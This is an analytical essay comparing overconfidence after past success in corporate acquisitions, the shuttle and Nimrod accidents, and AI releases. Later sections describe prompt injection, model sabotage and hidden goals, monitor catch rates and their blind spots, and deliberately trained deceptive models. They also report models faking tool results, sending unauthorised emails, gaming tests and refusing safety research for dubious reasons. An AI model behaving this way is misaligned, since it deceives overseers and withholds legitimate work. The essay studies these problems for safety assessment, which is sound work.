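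The timing of the survey is a more serious weakness. Managers gave all their ratings in 1996, after the deals, so the ratings may not match how confident they felt at the time. A manager who had just been through a disastrous acquisition could easily remember earlier ones as better than they were. This alone would create a correlation between high ratings of earlier deals and poor later results. Many of the three-year periods also overlap, because the same banks made several acquisitions, so the 167 deals provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

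Bennett and Snyder found a flaw in running totals of past results. It is probably less of a problem in Zollo's study, because Zollo used managers' opinions to predict share returns, and the opinions and returns were almost unrelated.

### When experience helps

Experience is different from perceived success, since a company can have plenty of experience without thinking that it has done well. Langosch and Tumlinson, in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, combined 89 studies covering 83,132 deals and found that more experienced acquirers do slightly better. The correlation was 0.03, so experience accounted for only about a thousandth of the variation in results. They found no reliable harm from experience in any group of studies they looked at.

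The correlation between experience and success depended on how the studies measured success. It was 0.01 when they used share prices and 0.03 when they used accounting ratios, neither distinguishable from zero, but 0.13 when managers rated their own results. Langosch and Tumlinson suggest that insiders can see benefits of experience that outsiders can't. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if experience improved managers' opinion of their work more than the work itself. The bank study favours the second explanation, since managers' ratings there had so little to do with returns, though the studies that used self-ratings covered only 1,867 deals in all.

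A small average can also hide cases in which experience matters a lot. *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* (Haleblian and Finkelstein, 1999) found a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance in data on 449 acquisitions. Companies with no experience or a great deal of it did best, and those in between did worst. Companies also did better when a target resembled the ones they had bought before. Haleblian and Finkelstein interpret this to mean that a company with a little experience applies it to deals that only look similar, and needs much more before it can tell when the old lessons don't fit.

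*Understanding Acquisition Performance* (2002) gives the example of Philip Morris, a tobacco company that had successfully taken over the brewer Miller. Philip Morris considered the soft-drink maker 7-Up reasonably similar to Miller and used the same methods there, but it lost $25 million and sold the business. The paper reports that this mistake may be common, since companies' second acquisitions did worse than their first, particularly when the two targets were in different industries.

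Hayward returned to the subject in a 2002 study of 214 acquisitions and asked which kind of earlier result most improves the next deal. As Zollo describes it, companies whose earlier acquisitions had made small losses did better in the next one than those whose earlier acquisitions had made gains. This supports a theory that small losses are especially instructive. A gain gives managers little reason to change anything, while a small loss makes them ask what went wrong without threatening their jobs. Madsen and Desai found that launch organisations learned more from bigger failures, but such organisations have to investigate a lost rocket, whereas nobody has to investigate a disappointing acquisition. The managers responsible for a very bad acquisition may defend it instead.

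### The case that falling returns are rational

Roll himself co-wrote the main objection to the overconfidence explanation. In *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*, Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009) point out that falling returns from deal to deal are not enough to show hubris. Their theoretical analysis implies that returns should also fall if chief executives are rational and learn from experience.

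Better valuation is one way this can happen. A new acquirer whose estimates are often badly wrong should bid low, because Roll's original argument implies that a high estimate is probably a mistake. Suppose a target is worth $100 million to the buyer, who cautiously offers $80 million. After several deals the buyer's estimates are more accurate, and it can safely offer $92 million for a similar target. It will then buy more of the companies it wants, but its greater skill at valuation has lowered its gain on each from $20 million to $8 million.

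*Corporate serial acquisitions* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2007) found that returns fell from deal to deal for chief executives who were more likely to be rational and rose for those more likely to suffer from hubris. A simple overconfidence explanation would predict the reverse. *Serial acquirer bidding* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2011) found that, in successive acquisitions of large American companies, both kinds of executive changed their bids in response to how investors had reacted to their previous deals. That could explain the rising returns, since an executive who starts by overpaying has the most to gain from listening to investors.

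The rise in a buyer's share price when it announces a deal can also understate the deal's value. If investors expect a company to keep making good acquisitions, its share price already includes some of the gains. *Acquirer Types and M&A Puzzles* (Macias, Rau and Stouraitis, 2022) adjusts for this in data on 55,482 acquisitions by 8,640 American companies. It estimates that the typical fifth acquisition by one of the most persistent acquirers was worth about twice as much as the market reaction suggested, and that acquisitions after the sixteenth were worth about seven times as much. *Revisiting acquirer returns* (Tunyi, 2020) also found evidence that earlier studies had understated buyers' gains.

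After this adjustment, returns no longer fell for the most persistent acquirers. Among less frequent acquirers, they fell only when the target was large. Macias and colleagues suggest that this decline may be one reason these companies eventually stop making acquisitions.

These objections seriously weaken any argument for overconfidence that relies only on falling returns. They don't fully account for Billett and Qian's results, because returns on the later deals in that study fell below zero. A rational buyer acting for its shareholders should stop bidding before the expected gain reaches zero. Anticipation can shrink a gain to almost nothing, but the share price should drop only if the deal was bad, or at least worse than investors had expected. The objections also apply less to Hayward and Hambrick, who compared the premiums of different companies rather than relying on a trend. Overconfidence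 probably affects some acquirers after success, but much of the average decline in returns may have other causes.

### Companies with lasting skill

A good record can also reflect real ability. In *Extraordinary acquirers*, Golubov, Yawson and Zhang (2015) found that lasting differences between companies explain as much of the variation in acquirers' returns as all the measured characteristics of the companies and deals combined. Returns tended to persist mainly among the best acquirers, so a very good record was a much better guide to a company's later returns than an ordinary one.

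The persistence remained when the chief executive changed, and the qualities of the wider management team didn't explain it, so the skill seems to belong to the organisation. A chief executive who takes personal credit for such a record is mistaken, even though the record is genuine.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Karolyi, Liao and Loureiro (2025) report that returns persist for serial acquirers in the United States but not for those elsewhere, which make up two-thirds of the total. Macias and colleagues found that the persistence came mostly from occasional acquirers. They think these companies look extraordinary because investors don't expect their deals, so the whole gain appears in the share price at once. Some of the apparent skill may therefore come from how researchers measure it.

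Averages are also unreliable here because the companies making acquisitions change over time. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* shows that acquirers' returns had been improving across the board, but a shift in the mix of buyers towards weaker ones hid this improvement in the average. An industry-wide average would be a similarly unreliable measure of whether AI developers were becoming more careful, because new developers keep joining.

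### How far the comparison with AI releases holds

Releases are rare enough that each success can strongly influence the people who decide on the next release. The company with twenty releases has about as much experience as the banks that did worst when they thought well of their past deals. It could also be near the bottom of Haleblian and Finkelstein's U, with enough experience to have established routines but not enough to know when those routines don't suit a new model. This is only a guess, since nobody knows where the bottom would be for AI releases.

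Bank managers and AI developers both get slow feedback. The managers couldn't tell how well their acquisitions had gone, and a developer can't tell whether a release without incidents was safe or lucky. The developer may be worse off, because outsiders can eventually use a bank's share price as an independent measure of its acquisitions. An AI company's share price mostly reflects how much money investors expect the company to make, so it can rise after a dangerous but popular release.

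This uncertainty makes it easy for staff to credit their filters when nothing goes wrong, even if no capable attacker tried to get past them. If something nearly goes wrong, they can blame an odd test or an unusual user. They would then be like the executive who counted five successes and dismissed five failures, and could become more confident after both kinds of event.

Hayward and Hambrick's results on boards suggest that weak oversight makes hubris more costly. A safety review by people who report to the chief executive has the same weakness as a board full of insiders. Even excellent reviewers may have to tell their employer to delay a product the whole company has worked on, which is one argument for outside review.

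Roll's argument about selection also applies to AI developers. A developer releases only the models that its assessments find safe enough. Even if its errors are equally likely in both directions, it will release more models that it judged too favourably than too harshly. A developer can allow for this by requiring a margin of safety, but a hubristic one takes each favourable assessment at face value.

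The comparison with AI releases fails in some important respects. Acquisitions often disappoint, so researchers can use ordinary results to measure overconfidence. Serious AI failures are so rare that an overconfident developer and a cautious one would probably have the same record for years. A release also has no equivalent of the acquisition premium. The closest might be how much testing a developer considers enough, but a developer may cut testing for reasons other than overconfidence, such as better tests or a competitor's upcoming release.

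Acquisitions and AI releases also differ in who bears the losses. When a company overpays for an acquisition, its shareholders lose and the target's shareholders gain. The buyer's investors therefore have good reason to object, and executives seem to listen when they do. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the developer and have no say in the release.

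In other ways, AI developers may be less prone to this kind of error than acquirers. They put releases through written tests and formal reviews, and past success did not hurt the banks that wrote down more of their methods. However, those banks were documenting how to combine two businesses, a process they could observe. An AI developer can write an equally thorough checklist for a danger it has never seen, and have no way of knowing whether the checklist works.

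Nobody appears to have published a direct study of whether safe releases make AI developers overconfident. Such a study would need risk estimates that staff wrote down before each release, so that hindsight couldn't change them as it may have changed the bank managers' ratings. Serious incidents are too rare to check the estimates against, but minor misbehaviour is common enough. OpenAI already forecasts how often a new model will misbehave and compares the forecasts with what happens. If developers also recorded what their executives expected, researchers could see whether those expectations became more optimistic after a run of safe releases, and whether the models had become safer.

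## What accident inquiries found about trust in past success

Accident investigators can often obtain memos, minutes and risk ratings that show what people believed before the accident. This kind of evidence is missing for AI releases. Inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles and a British military aircraft found that years of safe flights had led people to accept dangers they should have investigated.

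### Challenger: how seal damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and a layer of putty to protect them from the heat. The second ring was supposed to hold if the first failed.

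The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced signs of trouble to 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could stop the second ring from sealing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, disagreed, and the shuttle started flying in 1981 without a redesign of the joint.

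NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so engineers could see what had happened to the rings.

| Launch | What engineers found | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Did not discuss it in the reviews before the next launch |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted more erosion, because the calculated maximum was 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
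| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had got past first rings, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time | Judged the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had eroded too | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

In 1981 any erosion was a surprise, but by 1984 NASA had set a limit on how much was acceptable. The erosion in April 1985 was almost twice that limit. NASA and Thiokol blamed an inadequate leak test on that joint and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the result should also have made them doubt their calculations for the other joints.

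Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, told the commission that the constraint had required him to show before each launch that the latest damage was "within our experience base" and that the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. But that experience included all the damage that previous flights had survived, so each safe landing made it easier to approve the next launch.

One of the precautions probably made the damage more common. Technicians pumped air into the joint to check that the rings sealed, but the air could blow holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through during launch. NASA raised the air pressure for the main joints to 200 pounds per square inch in January 1984. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in those joints, but more than half of the later ones did. Thiokol and NASA knew the test made holes, but they wanted to be sure the joints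 passed it.

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying because they feared that cold would stiffen the rings. Managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damage and saw no pattern. The commission added the flights without damage and found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, but the joints were at 31°F when Challenger took off, far below that line. Including the undamaged flights would have given managers a strong reason to wait.

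### What Feynman thought the earlier flights proved

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, added his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, to its report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

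The 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, all completed without a loss, could hardly settle the disagreement between engineers and managers about the risk. A run like that had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right, and was almost certain if the managers were right. By Bayes' theorem, the record should have multiplied the odds in the managers' favour by less than 1.3. The zero-failure bound from 24 flights is about 12%, so the record alone could not rule out a risk ten times the engineers' estimate.

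Better evidence came from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets that NASA's range safety officer had looked at. Of these, 121 had failed, or about 4%. Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below one in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Either way, they had relied on their beliefs about their own programme rather than on the failure rate of earlier rockets.

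Later flights suggest that the engineers' estimate was much closer. By February 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk were one in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would be about 31%, compared with less than one in a million if the risk were one in 100,000.

Feynman also objected to treating flights with damaged rings as successes. NASA claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. He compared this to a bridge that stays up when an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. No engineer would say that the bridge had a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. He compared flying again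 under those conditions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

Feynman looked at the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to see whether the boosters were a special case. He found the same gradual loosening of standards. The original rule let a part fly for only half as long as two test samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at the shortest running time after which it had seen a crack, which removed the safety margin. It then argued that a cracked blade had not failed until it broke completely. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but he didn't think anyone had shown it.

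The shuttle's software was the exception, because a separate group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took errors found in testing very seriously even though no flight had been in danger. But managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests, whose success made them look unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

Engineers disagreed about the risk among themselves as well as with managers. Marshall's engineers put the chance of a main engine failure at one in 300, while the manufacturer's engineers put it at one in 10,000. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have exaggerated to protect NASA's funding, or sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their own engineers.

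### Whether the managers knew they were gambling

According to *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that the managers responsible for the joints knew or should have known about the danger. In this account, they failed to act or warn their superiors, and the accident was predictable.

Diane Vaughan's explanation is in some ways more worrying, because nobody had to decide to take a large risk or break a rule. As NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it, people gradually redefined what had been an anomaly as normal. Engineers found some damage, analysed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the next analysis started from that conclusion. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which information gets lost between the layers of an organisation even when nobody is hiding it. In February 1985,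 for example, an 18-page briefing at Marshall warned that cold made leaks more likely. The version that reached NASA's headquarters was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

In its official report on the second shuttle disaster, *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with Vaughan. It argued that the launches could be described as Russian roulette only in hindsight, because someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and each decision seemed correct. But this isn't independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of the chapter that makes this argument.

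The documents partly support both accounts. Mulloy and his colleagues reported the erosion at review after review, with calculations to justify accepting it, which people hiding a gamble don't usually do. Thiokol was also working on a better joint. But some people didn't regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Another Thiokol employee, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the problem. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system while work on a solution was still going on. The engineer who had drafted the request told the commission that he did it because he was asked to.

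Most likely, the managers had come to accept the damage as normal and some of the engineers had not. Feynman and Vaughan also disagree less than the dispute over roulette suggests, since Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves". His roulette comparison was about what a safe flight proves, regardless of what the people who approved it believed.

An organisation's response should depend on which account is right. If managers gamble knowingly, it can replace or punish them. If they have come to see the damage as normal, their replacements will inherit the same files, limits and precedents, and will probably reach the same decisions. Managers who see the damage as normal could also sincerely say that they had never lowered their standards, because their idea of what was acceptable had changed too.

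### Columbia: how foam strikes became a maintenance matter

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over the United States on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

NASA's original specifications did not allow the external fuel tank to shed any debris that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia's heat-resistant tiles, and technicians had to replace more than 300. The shuttle kept landing safely even though the tank continued to lose insulating foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that with each landing, engineers and managers seemed to see foam loss increasingly as inevitable. They came to call it a "turnaround" issue, meaning one that affected how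 long repairs took between flights.

NASA's paperwork made it easier to treat foam loss as normal. After a large piece of foam came off in 1983, NASA opened a formal anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next launch. It closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the shuttle, though the closing documents did not mention fixing the foam. After another large loss in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said that foam loss wasn't a safety issue. NASA later labelled such events "in-family", meaning they fell within its experience.

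NASA had also come close to disaster in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed its skin to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate that held an antenna. The mission's commander told the board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through. NASA switched to an improved material on the boosters and closed the matter.

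In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, a piece of foam about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters. It came from the same part of the tank as the pieces lost in 1983 and 1992. A group of image analysts recommended that NASA classify the loss as an anomaly, as it had every other such loss it knew about. Managers instead asked for a study, and its deadline slipped until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's. Meanwhile, the tank's managers argued that it was safe to fly because foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

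That argument used the wrong measure of exposure, because most of those flights had not lost a large piece from that part of the tank. The board eventually identified six earlier flights that had, and six safe landings are compatible with a chance of disaster of up to 39% for each flight that lost such a piece.

NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same part of the space shuttle's fuel tank on the next flight. The office had counted only the 61 most recent flights, which left out three known losses, and had assumed that no foam came off when cameras had no view of the area. When the Columbia accident board had all the images checked, NASA found two previously unnoticed losses. The true rate was about one flight in ten.

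Engineers saw foam strike Columbia in launch footage and asked for better images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers turned them down. The head of the mission management team kept repeating that foam was a maintenance problem. The board noted that, before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers had reversed the normal burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. For Columbia, engineers could hardly do so without the images they had requested.

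The board devoted a chapter to what Ride, who served on both inquiries, called "echoes" of Challenger. It compared NASA's experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to accommodate larger and larger departures from the design. It also found that the institutional causes of the first accident remained. NASA had made many changes after Challenger, but managers under pressure to save money had undone some of them and cut safety staff again. The reforms may have added to the false confidence, because people took the number of changes as evidence that the shuttle was now safe. They could also point to 87 missions since Challenger without a major accident.

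The Columbia board found no series of increasingly alarmed memos about foam like the one engineers had written about the seals before Challenger. Normalisation may have gone further by the time of Columbia, leaving fewer people to object.

### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in a speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), that the fire started when leaking fuel touched an exposed hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the inquiry, dates the design flaws to 1969, 1979 and 1989.

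Unlike the shuttle, the Nimrod had a safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took almost four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The people who wrote it concluded that the aircraft was safe, but they had missed the main dangers.

Haddon-Cave blamed errors, incompetence, cynicism and what he called a general malaise. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, he wrote in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, an extract from the published inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. He concluded that if the people writing it had taken proper care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

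Of the three accidents, the Nimrod crash is the closest parallel to an AI developer's safety case that rests on a record of safe releases. Rushby and colleagues' theory of certification requires the engineering argument in a safety case to be separate from the record. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did produce a separate document, but they looked less hard for hazards because they trusted the record. Anyone who later read the document as independent confirmation of the 30-year record was counting the same evidence twice.

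The 30 years of safe flying were still evidence that Nimrods rarely caught fire under the conditions in which they had flown. But Haddon-Cave listed several changes in his speech *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales. The air force had been using its Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s, and it kept postponing their retirement, so they were ageing and harder to maintain. The fleet had also had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that caused no alarm at the time, which he also called normalisation of deviance. The safety record therefore came from younger aircraft that were used less heavily, and people had counted some warnings as successes.

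If the safety case had openly included the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, a reviewer could have asked what had changed in that time. An unwritten assumption is harder to challenge, and its effect is harder to measure. Haddon-Cave couldn't separate the effect of this assumption from that of incompetence, since careless people might have produced an equally bad safety case for a brand-new aircraft.

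### How often tolerated anomalies stay harmless

Governments set up inquiries like these after disasters, so investigators rarely see the organisations that tolerated similar problems without a disaster. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each tolerate some anomaly and ten of them have a disaster. Investigators will visit those ten and find a tolerated anomaly every time. They would also find one every time if 500 of the 1,000 had a disaster. Their findings show that organisations that had disasters had often tolerated anomalies, but a manager needs to know how likely a tolerated anomaly is to lead to a disaster. Confusing the two is a form of base-rate neglect.

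Tolerated anomalies are common in complicated technology. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that every shuttle mission produced many of them, so an anomaly was not in itself a warning of catastrophe. If NASA had stopped for every anomaly, it might never have flown. Several good flights usually followed a bad one, which left engineers with mixed signals. NASA did ground the shuttle, sometimes for months, over problems it considered serious, such as faulty wiring.

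Hindsight also makes important warnings look more obvious than they were. The board tried to see events as NASA's staff had seen them, but it still called the October 2002 foam strike a "strong signal" in retrospect. It was more careful about what at first looked like a trend that NASA should have spotted. Five of the seven known foam losses from that part of the tank had happened on Columbia's flights, but the board realised that people had seen more of Columbia's losses because it had carried a suitable camera more often than most of the other shuttles.

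Feynman partly corrected for the bias of studying only failures by examining the shuttle's engines, which had not failed. He found loosened standards there too, which suggests that loosening standards is more common than disasters. The habit is therefore a poor predictor of any particular accident, though it can still raise the risk considerably. The inquiries are most convincing on how trust in past success changes decisions, because that evidence dates from before the accidents, but they can't show how often such trust leads to an accident.

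### Applying Vaughan's idea to AI products

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that AI companies risk repeating the failures behind Challenger. He applies Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents that act on a user's behalf. These models don't follow instructions consistently, and they are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Companies nevertheless let models take increasingly consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they lower their guard or stop having people check the results.

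The programmer Simon Willison responded in a 2025 post, also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, that the essay addressed a longtime worry of his. Prompt injection had not yet caused a headline-grabbing economic loss, and he wondered whether anyone would care about it before it did.

A company does much what NASA did with its limits on erosion if it requires a person to approve an agent's actions, sees thousands of approvals go by without trouble, and then drops the requirement. It is using a safe record built under human approval to justify removing that approval.

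Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance applies less well where there was no standard to depart from. NASA's written specifications ruled out debris, and its designers had expected no O-ring erosion, so investigators could trace each departure through the files. Many AI products never had an equivalent rule. If a company knows about prompt injection, warns its customers and releases the product anyway, it is taking an acknowledged risk, which may be unwise but isn't what Vaughan described. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company's internal standards have slipped, because they don't have the access to records that investigators had at NASA.

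NASA's engineers could also examine the burnt O-rings after almost every flight, but AI companies may not have comparable evidence of failures. A successful prompt injection may go unnoticed, so a company could become overconfident without ever having to explain away a warning. Rehberger describes this mistake when he writes that organisations confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". They can infer security from a clean record without having come to accept any known problem as normal.

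The comparison with the shuttle is also weaker because AI agents face attackers, who can choose their targets by value, while the risk from cold weather didn't depend on what the shuttle carried. This difference makes the danger worse. Criminals may well ignore an AI agent that can only summarise documents, then take an interest once it can make payments. A year without incidents would then show little about how the agent would cope with a serious attack. However, most failures of an office assistant do little harm and can be reversed, so companies can learn from mistakes in a way that NASA could not.

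A disaster would probably make people care about the risks, but perhaps not for long. NASA reorganised after the Challenger accident, yet it lost Columbia 17 years later for much the same organisational reasons.

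## How AI developers use their record in risk reports and release decisions

Most of the evidence on how AI developers reason about their records comes from what they choose to publish, because no board of inquiry has examined their memos as investigators examined NASA's. Anthropic has published its reasoning in unusual detail. Four times between October 2025 and August 2026, it argued that a new Claude model was probably safe partly because earlier models had shown no sign of dangerous goals. It became less confident in that conclusion over the period.

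### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) partly covers sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model that helps with safety research could misrepresent results so that researchers trust a safeguard that doesn't work. The assessment focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily to write code and generate data.

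Anthropic's main concern was that the model might have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". A model with such goals would pursue them across many ordinary tasks, take opportunities for sabotage and try to avoid discovery. The argument that Opus 4.6 has no such goals runs roughly as follows:

1. People have used Anthropic's earlier models very widely, including for fairly high-stakes work.
2. If any of those models had consistently pursued dangerous goals, somebody would probably have seen warning signs.
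3. Nobody has seen any, although Anthropic's staff and outside researchers have looked for them.
4. Anthropic's usual training process therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Opus 4.6 is similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and abilities, so a dramatic change in its goals is unlikely, and Anthropic would probably have caught a smaller change.
6. Opus 4.6 is therefore very unlikely to have dangerous goals.

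This argument is much better than the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Anthropic specifies the failure it wants to rule out, explains why people would have noticed it, and puts the reasoning in writing, where others can criticize it. Anthropic also argues that its tests found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and that the model probably could not hide such goals from those tests. It considers none of the three arguments sufficient alone.

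Anthropic also says the argument can't show in advance that all future models will be safe, because it works only if the company has experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable. The company adds that if somebody sabotaged the training data, two models with nearly identical training might have different goals.

The most awkward exception is a misaligned model that, to avoid getting caught, does nothing noticeable for months after its release. Anthropic concedes that in this case good behaviour in use would not be sufficient evidence of good goals. It considers the case very unlikely for current models because it would expect less successful attempts at concealment to have revealed the problem first. This is essentially the "sordid stumble" reply to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and Anthropic's risk assessment now partly depends on it.

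### Whether anyone would have noticed

The argument depends on the claim that dangerous goals would have produced visible signs. Anthropic used a Claude model to check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, produced for more than 90% of its employees. This monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a third summarised what remained. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

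In early tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and at least 98% of those in two smaller sets. Anthropic had not tested the process from end to end or run this evaluation on the filter that removed false alarms.

Such a system is more likely to catch repeated sabotage than a single act. As a rough calculation, suppose it samples one action in ten and recognises 91% of the sabotage it samples. It would then have a 9% chance of flagging a single act of sabotage, a 61% chance of flagging at least one of ten, and a 99% chance of flagging at least one of fifty. The real figures could be higher, because the monitor also reads the actions that led up to the sampled one. They could be lower, because a flag has to get past the filter and a model hiding its sabotage might be harder to catch than the simulated attacks.

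A clean record is good evidence that a model does not commit sabotage all the time, but it does little to rule out sabotage that happens once or twice. Anthropic similarly says its case is weaker against goals that appear only in particular circumstances, and it assumes that Opus 4.6 may have some rare, undiscovered problems of this kind.

Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage outside the company and relied on users and researchers to report strange behaviour. It expected to hear about a significant fraction of the most consequential incidents, and it estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were investigating its released models at any time in ways that might reveal serious misalignment. But it had made only a modest effort to check whether people's reports were reliable, even among its own staff. A user might also never notice that a model had quietly steered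 a research project in the wrong direction, and so never report it.

A model's deployment record can also affect whether a developer trusts it to test later models. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score some of its tests of Opus 4.6. It trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their work, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected since its release. If Opus 4.5 had a hidden problem, its clean record would have made Anthropic more likely to wrongly trust both Opus 4.6 and the tests of it.

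Finally, whether a record is clean depends on what counts as a warning. In testing, Opus 4.6 sometimes faked the results of tools that had failed, as other recent models did, and in rare cases it sent emails without authorisation. Anthropic plausibly attributed such behaviour to overeagerness to finish a task rather than to a dangerous goal. But NASA's engineers also had a plausible explanation for each eroded seal. The claim that nobody has seen a warning sign therefore depends on what Anthropic classifies as one.

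### Whether the new model resembles the old ones

Anthropic says Opus 4.6 differs from Opus 4.5 "to a moderate degree in several ways", but it withheld some details to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders therefore can't check how similar the two models are.

Readers can see a list of changes that would put the assessment in doubt. The list includes a new model with five times as much reinforcement learning, a gain in reasoning worth at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025, and use in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. Writing these limits down beforehand makes it harder for the company to decide later that a large change was small.

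Small changes from one model to the next can still add up. If each model has a 95% chance of inheriting its predecessor's good behaviour, the chance that ten models in a row all do so is only about 60%. Anthropic tests each new model and monitors how people use it rather than relying on inheritance alone. But if a weakness in the monitoring hides a problem in one model, it can hide the same problem in the next.

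Anthropic has some evidence that its tests resemble real use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that passed a particular test without solving the underlying problem, and Anthropic says such problems generally appeared in testing before release as well as afterwards. The closest counterexample it knew of was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had missed this, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found it before the public release.

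This shows that the tests are good at finding common and fairly harmless faults. It is weaker evidence that they can find serious ones, for the same reason that OpenAI's success in forecasting everyday misbehaviour is little evidence that it can forecast catastrophes.

### How much the earlier models can prove

Anthropic lists 17 Claude models released before Opus 4.6. Even if it were certain that none of them had dangerous goals and that each was an independent trial of the training process, the zero-failure bound would be 16%. The record alone would therefore be compatible with the process producing a dangerous model about one time in six.

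Even that overstates the evidence, because the models are related and Anthropic changed its methods along the way. The oldest models were also too limited to commit serious sabotage, whatever goals they had. Only the last few are a real test, and so few successes are weak evidence of safety.

A verdict of "very low" risk must therefore rest mostly on other evidence, such as the tests of Opus 4.6, its limited abilities, and reasons to think that ordinary training rarely creates dangerous goals. Evidence for the last of these comes from Anthropic's attempts to train misaligned models deliberately. One model misbehaved in some settings but not others. Models trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when questioned, and researchers had to train another further before it stopped confessing its hidden objective. If dangerous and well-hidden goals are this hard to create on purpose,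 they are probably hard to create by accident. But most of these experiments used older and weaker models than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't say how likely it thought dangerous goals were before it considered the record, so readers can't tell how much difference the record made.

### How the argument changed

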